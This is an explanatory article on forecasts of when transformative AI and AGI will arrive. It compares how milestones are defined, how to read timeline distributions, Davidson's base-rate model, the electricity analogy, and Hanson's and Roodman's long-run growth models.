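# Reference classes and vantage points in forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

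## What the forecasts are about and how to read them

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human workers, or change the economy as deeply as industrialisation did, range from a year or two away to the second half of this century. AI companies, university researchers, economists and experienced forecasters all produce these forecasts, which people in the field call *timelines*. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is moving. But much of the spread arises because forecasters give similar names to different events and compare AI with different episodes from the past.

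Two forecasts from spring 2026 show the difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence in the April and May round. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that an AI able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company would exist by mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the group had moved to still earlier dates. Kokotajlo is near one end of the range, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) lists him among the most alarmed voices in a small community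 whose premises many people contest.

Twenty-two years separate the two dates. Part of the gap closes once one asks what exactly would happen in 2050 and what in 2028.

### The milestones

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, traces the definition to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. The definition depends on an AI system's effects rather than its abilities. A system that could do only half of what people do would qualify if that were enough to remake the economy, while one that could do everything but sat unused in a laboratory would not. Because it is hard to check whether a change is as large as the Industrial Revolution, forecasters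 often substitute a measurable change, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. That is a high bar, since an economy that doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth would double in under four years at 20%.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at or above human level, but forecasters define "nearly all" and "human level" differently. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a much stricter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that equalled an average employee at two thirds of office work might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail the institute's.

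Other definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. The forecasting website Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robots. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours complains that this definition is too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and too loose because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues also describe a definition that leaves out jobs and scores an AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, including memory and reasoning.

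Surveys of AI researchers mostly use two further milestones. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the largest of these surveys, defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Older surveys used a weaker definition, which required only that the machine carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Full automation of labour* is the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As 80,000 Hours observes, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI would seem to have reached full automation of labour, or very nearly. Both milestones cover physical work, such as plumbing, which the panel's AGI leaves out.

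Kokotajlo's milestone is far narrower than any of these. The AI Futures Project calls it the *automated coder*. It arrives when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The milestone depends only on what the company would prefer, so it can be met without any layoffs, and it doesn't cover other occupations. The group focuses on programming because AI that writes software can also speed up the development of better AI, and its later milestones follow that path. A *superhuman AI researcher* arrives when the company would make the same choice about its research staff, even if the alternative were a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means by "AGI".

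People worried about AI's dangers may have other events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several events that a "timeline" can date, including human extinction and the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome.

### Existing, deployed, felt

Two forecasters who share a definition may still be predicting dates for different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and perhaps without anyone being able to prove it, because laboratory tests cover only narrow tasks. Next, companies deploy it in products and working routines that many people use. Finally, it measurably affects productivity, the labour market or the balance of power between states.

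Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will arrive, while economists forecast its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 can therefore both be right. For example, a company could finish a system in 2030 that can do most office work, but keep it in-house for a time for legal or security reasons. Once it was on sale, customers would have to find out where it helps, rewrite their procedures and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Many would let staff numbers fall through retirement rather than dismissal, so the employment statistics would change last.

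The automated coder belongs to the first stage and transformative AI to the third. Full automation of labour is harder to place. Sarma and colleagues treat it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording AI Impacts gives requires only that people *could* build the machines, which puts it in the first stage. The panel's AGI falls between stages. It must be commercially available, and the panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that it exists. That agreement would probably come after the first working system, perhaps years after if the panel argued over it. This alone makes the panel's date of 2050 somewhat later than the same people's forecast of bare capability would be.

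The time between the stages is disputed. In American manufacturing, productivity did not rise across the sector until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues therefore keep the three stages to ask what someone is predicting, but warn against assuming that the old delays will hold.

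### Reading a timeline

A timeline should be stated as a probability distribution over dates. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The *median* is 2040, so in this person's view AGI is as likely to come by then as after. The years 2032 and 2060 are the *quartiles*, and half the probability lies between them. A newspaper that reports this forecast as "AGI in 2040" leaves out the most informative part, that this person would be only mildly surprised if AGI arrived in 2032 or 2060. The later quartile is 20 years from the median and the earlier one is 8. Timelines are often skewed this way because AGI can't arrive before today, but there is no limit to how long it could be delayed.

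Survey designers can collect such a distribution by fixing the probability and asking for the year ("by when is there a 50% chance?"), or by fixing the year and asking for the probability.

The median is easily confused with the most likely single year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year as the forecasters' central estimate. The forecasters later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can easily differ. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, with 5% for 2026 and 30% shared among 2028, 2029 and 2030. The cumulative probability then reaches 50% only at the end of 2030, so the median is 2030.

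A forecast also has to allow for the event never happening, or happening after the period in question. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked two questions: how likely AGI is before 2100 and, if it does come before then, when. The median expert answered 80% to the first. The year 2050 answers only the second, so it is a *conditional median*, and the quartiles around it, 2039 and 2065, are conditional too. Multiplying the conditional probability for each year by 80% gives an ordinary forecast. If the panel's figures are treated as one person's beliefs (a simplification, because different experts may have supplied the middle answer to each question), the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. It is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so reading 2050 as the experts' even-odds year overstates their confidence.

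Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, attaches a different kind of condition. In August 2026 it announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. Its members admitted that they had been unclear about this before, so the April forecast of mid-2028 is somewhat ambiguous. Respondents to the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) likewise assumed that science would continue undisrupted. Forecasts that exclude a deliberate slowdown give earlier dates than forecasts of what will actually happen, and the more likely a slowdown is, the larger the difference. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which contains their November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for the kind of slowdown that the forecast assumes will not happen.

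These adjustments do not resolve the disagreement between the panel and the AI Futures Project. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. That milestone requires at least roughly as much capability as the panel's AGI, yet the panel's figures imply only about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. The panel answered half a year earlier, before some of the evidence that changed the forecasts of Kokotajlo's group, and its test adds conditions about price and public availability. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a decade.

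The average of a group's forecasts does not show whether its members disagree with each other or are each unsure. If five forecasters are certain of 2030 and five are certain of 2070, the average of their curves is the same as for ten people who each think the two years equally likely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* addresses this by plotting the middle half of the individual curves as a shaded band around the combined one.

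### Outside views and inside views

One of the main ways to make a forecast is to build an estimate from the details of the case at hand, which is called an *inside view*. For example, a builder might estimate that a new kitchen will take six weeks, allowing one week to strip out the old kitchen, two for plumbing and wiring, two to fit the cabinets, and one for tiles and paint.

The couple could instead ask ten neighbours who have had the same work done. Say the middle answer is eleven weeks, and eight of the ten jobs overran. An estimate that starts from the record of similar cases is an *outside view*. The ten kitchens are the *reference class*, and eight in ten is the *base rate* of overrunning within it. A base rate can also be a speed or a duration, such as the eleven weeks. The great advantage of this method is that the neighbours' totals include delays no builder puts on a schedule,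 such as late deliveries and rotten floorboards. But the totals don't account for whatever is unusual about this kitchen. If the cabinets are already in the garage, the couple has good reason to expect the work to take a little less than eleven weeks.

The couple also has to decide which neighbours to ask. If their house is a century old, perhaps only three of the ten kitchens are comparable, and those took 15, 16 and 30 weeks. The smaller class is more like their own case, but it has so few jobs that one very late job can change the average a lot. The couple can't settle by arithmetic whether to use ten kitchens or three.

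The choice of reference class matters more for AI, and the historical record helps less. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value because nobody has yet built a machine that does all human work. Forecasters still use them. Some count how often ambitious research programmes reached their goals. Others look to the spread of electricity or past accelerations in economic growth, ask how much computation the human brain performs, or extend the trend of AI's recent progress. A class full of long struggles and failures produces late dates, while extending a steep trend produces early ones, so two careful people can differ by decades without either making a calculation error.

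### Where the forecasters stand

A forecaster's *vantage point* consists of what they can see, what they trained in, whom they talk to and what they stand to gain. *Insiders*, people who work or recently worked at the companies building the most capable models, see the next generation of systems before anyone else. They also chose to work there, usually because they expected a lot from AI, and their employers need to raise money. AI researchers in general know the technology and have less at stake in a particular answer, though as 80,000 Hours remarks, expertise in one type of algorithm does not make someone a good judge of trends across the field.

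*Superforecasters* have documented records of accurate short-term forecasts on many subjects, mostly political and economic. Their habits of weighing evidence should help, but most know less about AI than AI researchers do, and skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Economists know how earlier technologies spread, but they watch output, wages and employment, where a new capability shows up late, if at all. Investors rarely publish timelines. Sarma and colleagues interpret investors' spending as an informed bet, but a data centre can pay for itself on ordinary AI products, so investors can have reason to build one without believing in AGI.

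Some researchers put the same questions to several of these groups to compare their answers. Tetlock (2026) and co-authors did this in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, with academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The rival dates in headlines are almost never answers to the same question. But a forecaster's position explains only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

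## Base rates from earlier research goals

The simplest outside view of when AGI will arrive ignores nearly everything people know about AI. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s without success, so a forecaster can ask how long similar research goals usually take and how much weight to give the decades of failure. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, develops this approach in detail.

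Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most accounts treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. He counts as AGI any program or set of programs that can match every human at virtually all cognitive tasks without costing more than a person would.

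### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. After three sunrises, the rule gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth.

By the end of 2020, AGI research had seen 64 failed years and no successes. Laplace's two additions make that one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

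Before the first year of research, the only data are the imaginary success and the imaginary failure, so the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in year one and 91% within ten years. The first-year figure is much too high, because ambitious research projects almost never finish in their first year, as people knew in 1956. Because the rule starts so high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

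The early figures also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last, even when nothing about AI differs. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance of success within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. If each attempt lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. One is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at one half. It reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it.

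The number of *virtual successes* is the number of imaginary successes in the starting record, and it controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 100 attempts fail. With one virtual success, the probability for the next attempt falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with 0.1, it falls to 1/1100. Davidson finds both extremes unreasonable and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1.

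The start date determines how many failures to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, though one could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting all those years equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but technology moved very slowly in most of them. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

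The fourth input is the definition of a trial. It can be a calendar year, or a given increase in research effort or computation.

With one virtual success the arithmetic is simple. Write the first-trial probability as 1/X. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(X + *n*). The fractions cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is

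*k* / (X − 1 + *n* + *k*).

Setting X to 2 reproduces Laplace's 16/81. Davidson's central choice for calendar years is X = 300, which is equivalent to thinking in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years. After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the following 16 years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful explanation with diagrams, mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability, which is 1/300.

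The 64 failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. In this model, someone who gives AGI less than a 1% chance by 2036 must have believed from the outset that it would probably take more than 1,500 years, so the record of failure alone can't justify such a low estimate. The record does limit optimistic forecasts, because with a 1956 start, even Laplace's first-trial probability of one half gives no more than a 20% chance by 2036.

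If the calendar-year calculation is rerun from the end of 2026, there are 70 failures and 10 years left, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate has fallen by more than a third during six years in which AI advanced very fast. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had not advanced at all, because the formula counts only the years that passed without AGI. Most of the fall comes from the shorter window, since the formula still gives 4.2% for the next 16 years, through 2042.

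### Where one in 300 comes from

Because the first-trial probability matters most, so does the choice of reference class. Davidson uses four classes and considers all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious scientific field | above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | most informative |
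| Transformative technologies that fields were attempting in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | least informative |

The main reason to take AGI seriously is that scientists and engineers have set out to do very hard things before and done them. Several well-funded organisations are now trying to build AGI. Davidson lists 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years.

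The list includes only successes, so the median of its 11 cases is hard to interpret. Suppose that scientists in 1850 had set themselves a hundred ambitious goals, reached 11 of them after about 75 years and never reached the other 89. A historian listing great achievements would find 11 cases with a median of about 75 years and no sign of the 89 failures. Such lists also favour quick projects, because a goal set in 1850 that takes 300 years can't appear on one until 2150.

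This selection effect makes a large difference. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years means X = 76, and the formula gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson tries to correct for the bias by assuming only a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which means X = 300 and lowers the probability to 4.2%. The correction goes in the right direction, but its size is a guess because Davidson did not count failed projects.

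A better list would begin with goals that people announced before anyone knew the outcome. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that seemed wildly ambitious when people predicted them between about 1850 and 1920, and checking what share came true. The report's reviewers proposed a class of ancient ambitions, such as immortality, flying to the moon and turning lead into gold cheaply. Of those three, people have achieved only the flight to the moon, after a very long wait.

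The next reference class tests whether the method implies an implausibly high rate of invention. If AGI should be given a decent chance because a serious field is working on it, so should other technologies that serious fields are working on. Davidson supposes that researchers were attempting ten transformative technologies in 2020. If fewer than 0.5 of them are expected to arrive per decade, the first-trial probability is below 1/100. If fewer than 0.25 are expected, it is below 1/300. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested some candidates, including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Both the figure of ten and the expected rate are rough, and Davidson puts very little weight on the exact numbers.

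The rarity of developments that transform work and society gives another upper limit on the annual probability of AGI. In any year, AGI must be less likely than the arrival of *some* development on that scale. Davidson assumes that history contains two and spreads the chance across the years in proportion to technological progress, so a modern year gets a far larger share than an ancient one. The resulting limit is 1/130. This also quantifies a common objection, that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But two cases are a very small sample, and perhaps neither had effects as large as AGI's would be.

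The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts looked at notable conjectures that it had not picked for their difficulty, and found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Davidson still ranks this reference class last, arguing that proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one of the reviewers, thought it was more relevant, as evidence of how often breakthroughs happen.

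The mathematical rate has a further problem that it did not have in 2021, because AI systems now settle famous conjectures themselves. The old figure of 1/170 described how fast human mathematicians worked through hard problems. An updated figure would partly measure the progress of AI, which is evidence that this exercise is meant to exclude.

Davidson chose the preferred range, 1/1000 to 1/100, by judgment after considering all four classes, not by combining them with a formula. Davidson thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. The preferred range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

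### Counting researchers and computers

These calculations count a year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI, the same as a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore uses two other definitions of a trial.

One is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. With percentages, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This suits a forecaster who doesn't know, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much work AGI will take. It also allows for the fact that each advance tends to need more research than the last.

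Davidson sets the first-trial probability by assuming that the calendar-year figures are right for a field growing at a typical rate. The number of researchers in the United States, adjusted for quality, grew an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI seems to have grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers, a rough stand-in for the number of researchers, rose about 11% a year over two decades.

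At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 failed years become about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The same formula then gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, about double the calendar-year answer. Faster growth adds both failures and future chances, but the future chances matter more here because, with X at 300, even 160 failures are not very surprising.

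The other definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. This version assumes that computation drives progress in AI. Davidson converts between researchers and computation using an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. So Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

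The forecast then depends on spending. GPT-3, which had the largest known training run in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. The forecast gives AGI a 7% chance by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion. Variants that use estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution give higher figures, and Davidson's central estimate for this way of counting is 15%.

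The overall estimate is a weighted average. Each of the three definitions starts with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. Davidson then shifts weight towards the versions that gave a higher probability of no AGI by 2020. For example, if one version had given this a 50% chance and another had given it 25%, equal weights would become two thirds and one third.

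The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, ranging from 1% with pessimistic choices for all the inputs to 18% with optimistic ones. The central estimate for 2100 is only 20%, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 80%, under a somewhat different definition of AGI. Much of the difference probably comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately leaves out, above all what AI systems can already do.

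That omission could also make the forecast's probabilities for the early years too high. In 2021, someone could look at the best AI systems and judge that AGI would not arrive within five years, which the person in isolation could not do. Davidson shows how to allow for this by assuming no AGI by 2025, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. That assumption proved true, so 4.6% is closer than 8.0% to what the method implies today.

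### Objections to the first trial

The LessWrong forum has a copy of Epoch AI's explanation, titled *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. One reader there called the whole approach "useless" and objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and that even if it had one, that probability would give no information about later trials.

The complaint has some merit. Nobody at Dartmouth could have built AGI within a year. Research is also cumulative, so successive years are not independent trials with the same chance of success. Yet with these inputs, the model makes the first year of research the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

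Davidson replies in Appendix 12 that the forecaster can drop the trials. The inputs together determine a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, and the forecaster can adopt that distribution directly. With X = 300 and one virtual success, it gives a 25% chance of success within the first century of effort, a 50% chance within three centuries, and a 20% chance that AGI takes more than twelve centuries. The figure of 1/300 then only sets how hard AGI is assumed to be, and the forecaster doesn't have to believe that a random draw decided whether AGI arrived in 1957.

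The curve still has the wrong shape in its early years, so Davidson tests how much this matters. In an alternative model, researchers must reach several independent goals to achieve AGI. The chance of AGI then starts near zero, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. Davidson keeps the chance of success in the first century the same as before. The estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and to 6.9% with a hundred. Davidson argues from cases like this that any reasonable curve would change the answer by less than a factor of two, but admits the argument is not conclusive.

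This reply answers the objection that the first trial is fictitious, but only for a forecaster who has no idea how much work remains. The alternative model assumes only that researchers have yet to reach at least one of the goals. If instead three independent goals are still out of reach after 64 years, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of reaching all three by then is 0.8%. A forecaster who knew that AI had already met most of the requirements and was getting close to the rest would have reason to give probabilities well above Davidson's. The reply also depends on the 25% chance of success in the first century, which is based largely on the list of 11 successes.

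The economist Robin Hanson was one of four academics who reviewed a draft of the report. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Hanson complained about papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout. Hanson was more worried that if the true distribution is concentrated around some later period, a curve that falls steadily from the start will be most wrong about the earliest dates. Hanson would have trusted such a simple model more for a median than for the small probability of an early arrival, which is the report's main result. Davidson's test with several goals partly addresses this worry, but it covers only a few of the possible shapes of the distribution.

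The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of the draft's final figure, 7.3%. They thought a wider range was appropriate because the question and many of the inputs are vague. They also suggested that evidence this thin may not support any exact probability.

Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. He thought its estimate was as reasonable as any other single number, but he would not have bet money on it. He doubted that Davidson had found all the relevant factors. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in a row, a forecaster would also have to reset the inputs after each one.

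Halpern's main objection was to merging many uncertain models into one probability, because the merged figure doesn't show how little confidence it deserves. This can affect decisions. Suppose that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Suppose also that four of five equally credible models imply that AGI is far away and the fifth implies that it is near. Preparing is then worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who goes by the average will not prepare. Someone who wants to limit their worst possible regret will prepare, because their regret could be at most 1 if they prepare but 2 if they don't.

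## Comparisons with electricity, past growth accelerations and the human brain

Davidson's base rates for AGI treat it as a research goal that people either reach or miss. They don't help estimate how fast a finished system would change an economy, and they leave out the human brain, the one general intelligence known to work. Other forecasters start from economic change or from the brain. Economists compare AI with electricity to estimate the delay between a new capability and its effect on output. People who study growth over thousands of years try to predict when the next social change as large as the Industrial Revolution will come. Forecasters who compare AI with the brain try to predict when the capability itself will arrive.

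### How factories took up electricity

In the late 1980s American businesses were buying many computers, yet productivity was growing slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found a precedent in the electric motor. According to *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, History News Network's summary of his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879 and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

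By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. The delay was therefore about four decades measured from the first generating stations, or about two measured from the turn of the century.

The reason was that factory buildings had been designed around steam power. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to be close to the shaft, so owners built upwards, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories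 could then spread over a single storey, with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest.

But this required a new factory and people who knew how to design one. Owners whose steam-powered factories still worked had little reason to scrap them. David credits the spread of small motors with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

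Computers eventually followed a similar course. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about ten years. But in a longer version of the essay, David (1989) warned that the analogy would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades, through people and institutions that stay in control of it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

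Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. Methods can improve in months, but a hospital that wants to use an AI model to decide who gets treatment needs evidence that it works there, staff who know when to overrule it, and someone who will accept responsibility for its mistakes. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that an American medical software company sold to hospitals. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of the cases.

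They also doubt that AI is spreading as fast as it seems. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Personal computers spread more slowly, but they cost households a lot of money, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

The main objection to the comparison is that a sufficiently capable AI could read a company's manuals, rewrite its software and teach its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further and expects a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new employee would, with an email account and access to the usual programs. Employers already know how to take on staff, so they would have little to reorganise. On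 this view, firms may never build weaker AI systems into their procedures, because a system that needs no such effort will arrive first, and the economic effect would then come late but suddenly.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. A clinical trial takes as long as the disease takes to develop. Regulators, insurers and courts work at their own pace, and people can learn how a system fails in ordinary use only after it is deployed. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and aircraft, but less so for work that is done entirely on computers and can be redone if it goes wrong, which includes much of the work of AI companies.

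Programming is therefore a useful test, because AI is unusually good at it and few laws restrict its use there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. But another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

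The gap between 180% and 30% resembles what happened in factories that installed an electric motor but kept the old shaft. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade customers to want it, and faster coding helps little with any of that. But a 30% increase in releases within a few years is fast compared with the spread of the electric motor, which had barely entered factories two decades after the first generating stations. Most of the tools in use during the study period helped programmers rather than replacing them, so the study can't show what Aschenbrenner's remote worker would do.

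The two camps' views are closer than their slogans. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mostly about whether that will happen soon, and the history of electricity has no bearing on that question.

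The comparison with electricity can be used to forecast when AI will be deployed and have its effects, but only by starting from a date the forecaster already has for the capability. A person who expects AGI in 2032 and believes in a lag of 20 to 40 years should expect the large economic effects between 2052 and 2072. Someone who thinks that AI will do most of the work of its own deployment might expect them in the mid-2030s.

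### Hanson's growth modes

Two decades before he reviewed Davidson's base rates, Robin Hanson proposed a different kind of outside view. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits estimates of world output over two million years with a few long periods, or modes, of steady growth. While people lived by hunting, their economy doubled about every 224,000 years. Farming brought the doubling time down to 909 years and industry to 6.3 years. The world economy has never doubled that fast because, in Hanson's model, it is still partway through the change from farming to industry.

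The farming economy therefore grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming economy. If another transition brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. In *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson used a more familiar doubling time of 15 years for industry, which gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks the most likely cause is intelligent machines, particularly software copies of human brains, though the growth figures are not evidence for any particular technology.

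The timing comes from another pattern, which is that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one took over. Output today is roughly 200 times what it was in 1700, so by this pattern the industrial mode should be nearly over. Hanson concluded only that the figures "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century.

Even that may be generous, because the pattern consists of only two transitions, and they were not much alike. In Hanson's fit, farming replaced hunting, whereas industry worked alongside farming and took over more smoothly. Two cases are enough to show that growth can speed up a hundredfold, which most people would otherwise find hard to believe, but they are very little evidence about when it will happen again.

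### Roodman's curve

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, dropped the separate modes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) assumes that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger. Without some refinements, the equation is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*ᴮ

where *Y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes, as in most economic forecasts. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got a *B* of about 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by 46% each time the economy doubles.

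If the first doubling of output takes 20 years, the next takes about 14, and the ones after that about nine, six and four. Even infinitely many doublings would take only about 63 years in total, so the equation makes output infinite on a definite date. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks, which turn the single date into a range with a median of 2047.

Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't suggest that it will. The result implies that the growth pattern of the past 12,000 years must end within decades. Roodman also found that adding natural resource depletion to the model could make the economy collapse instead.

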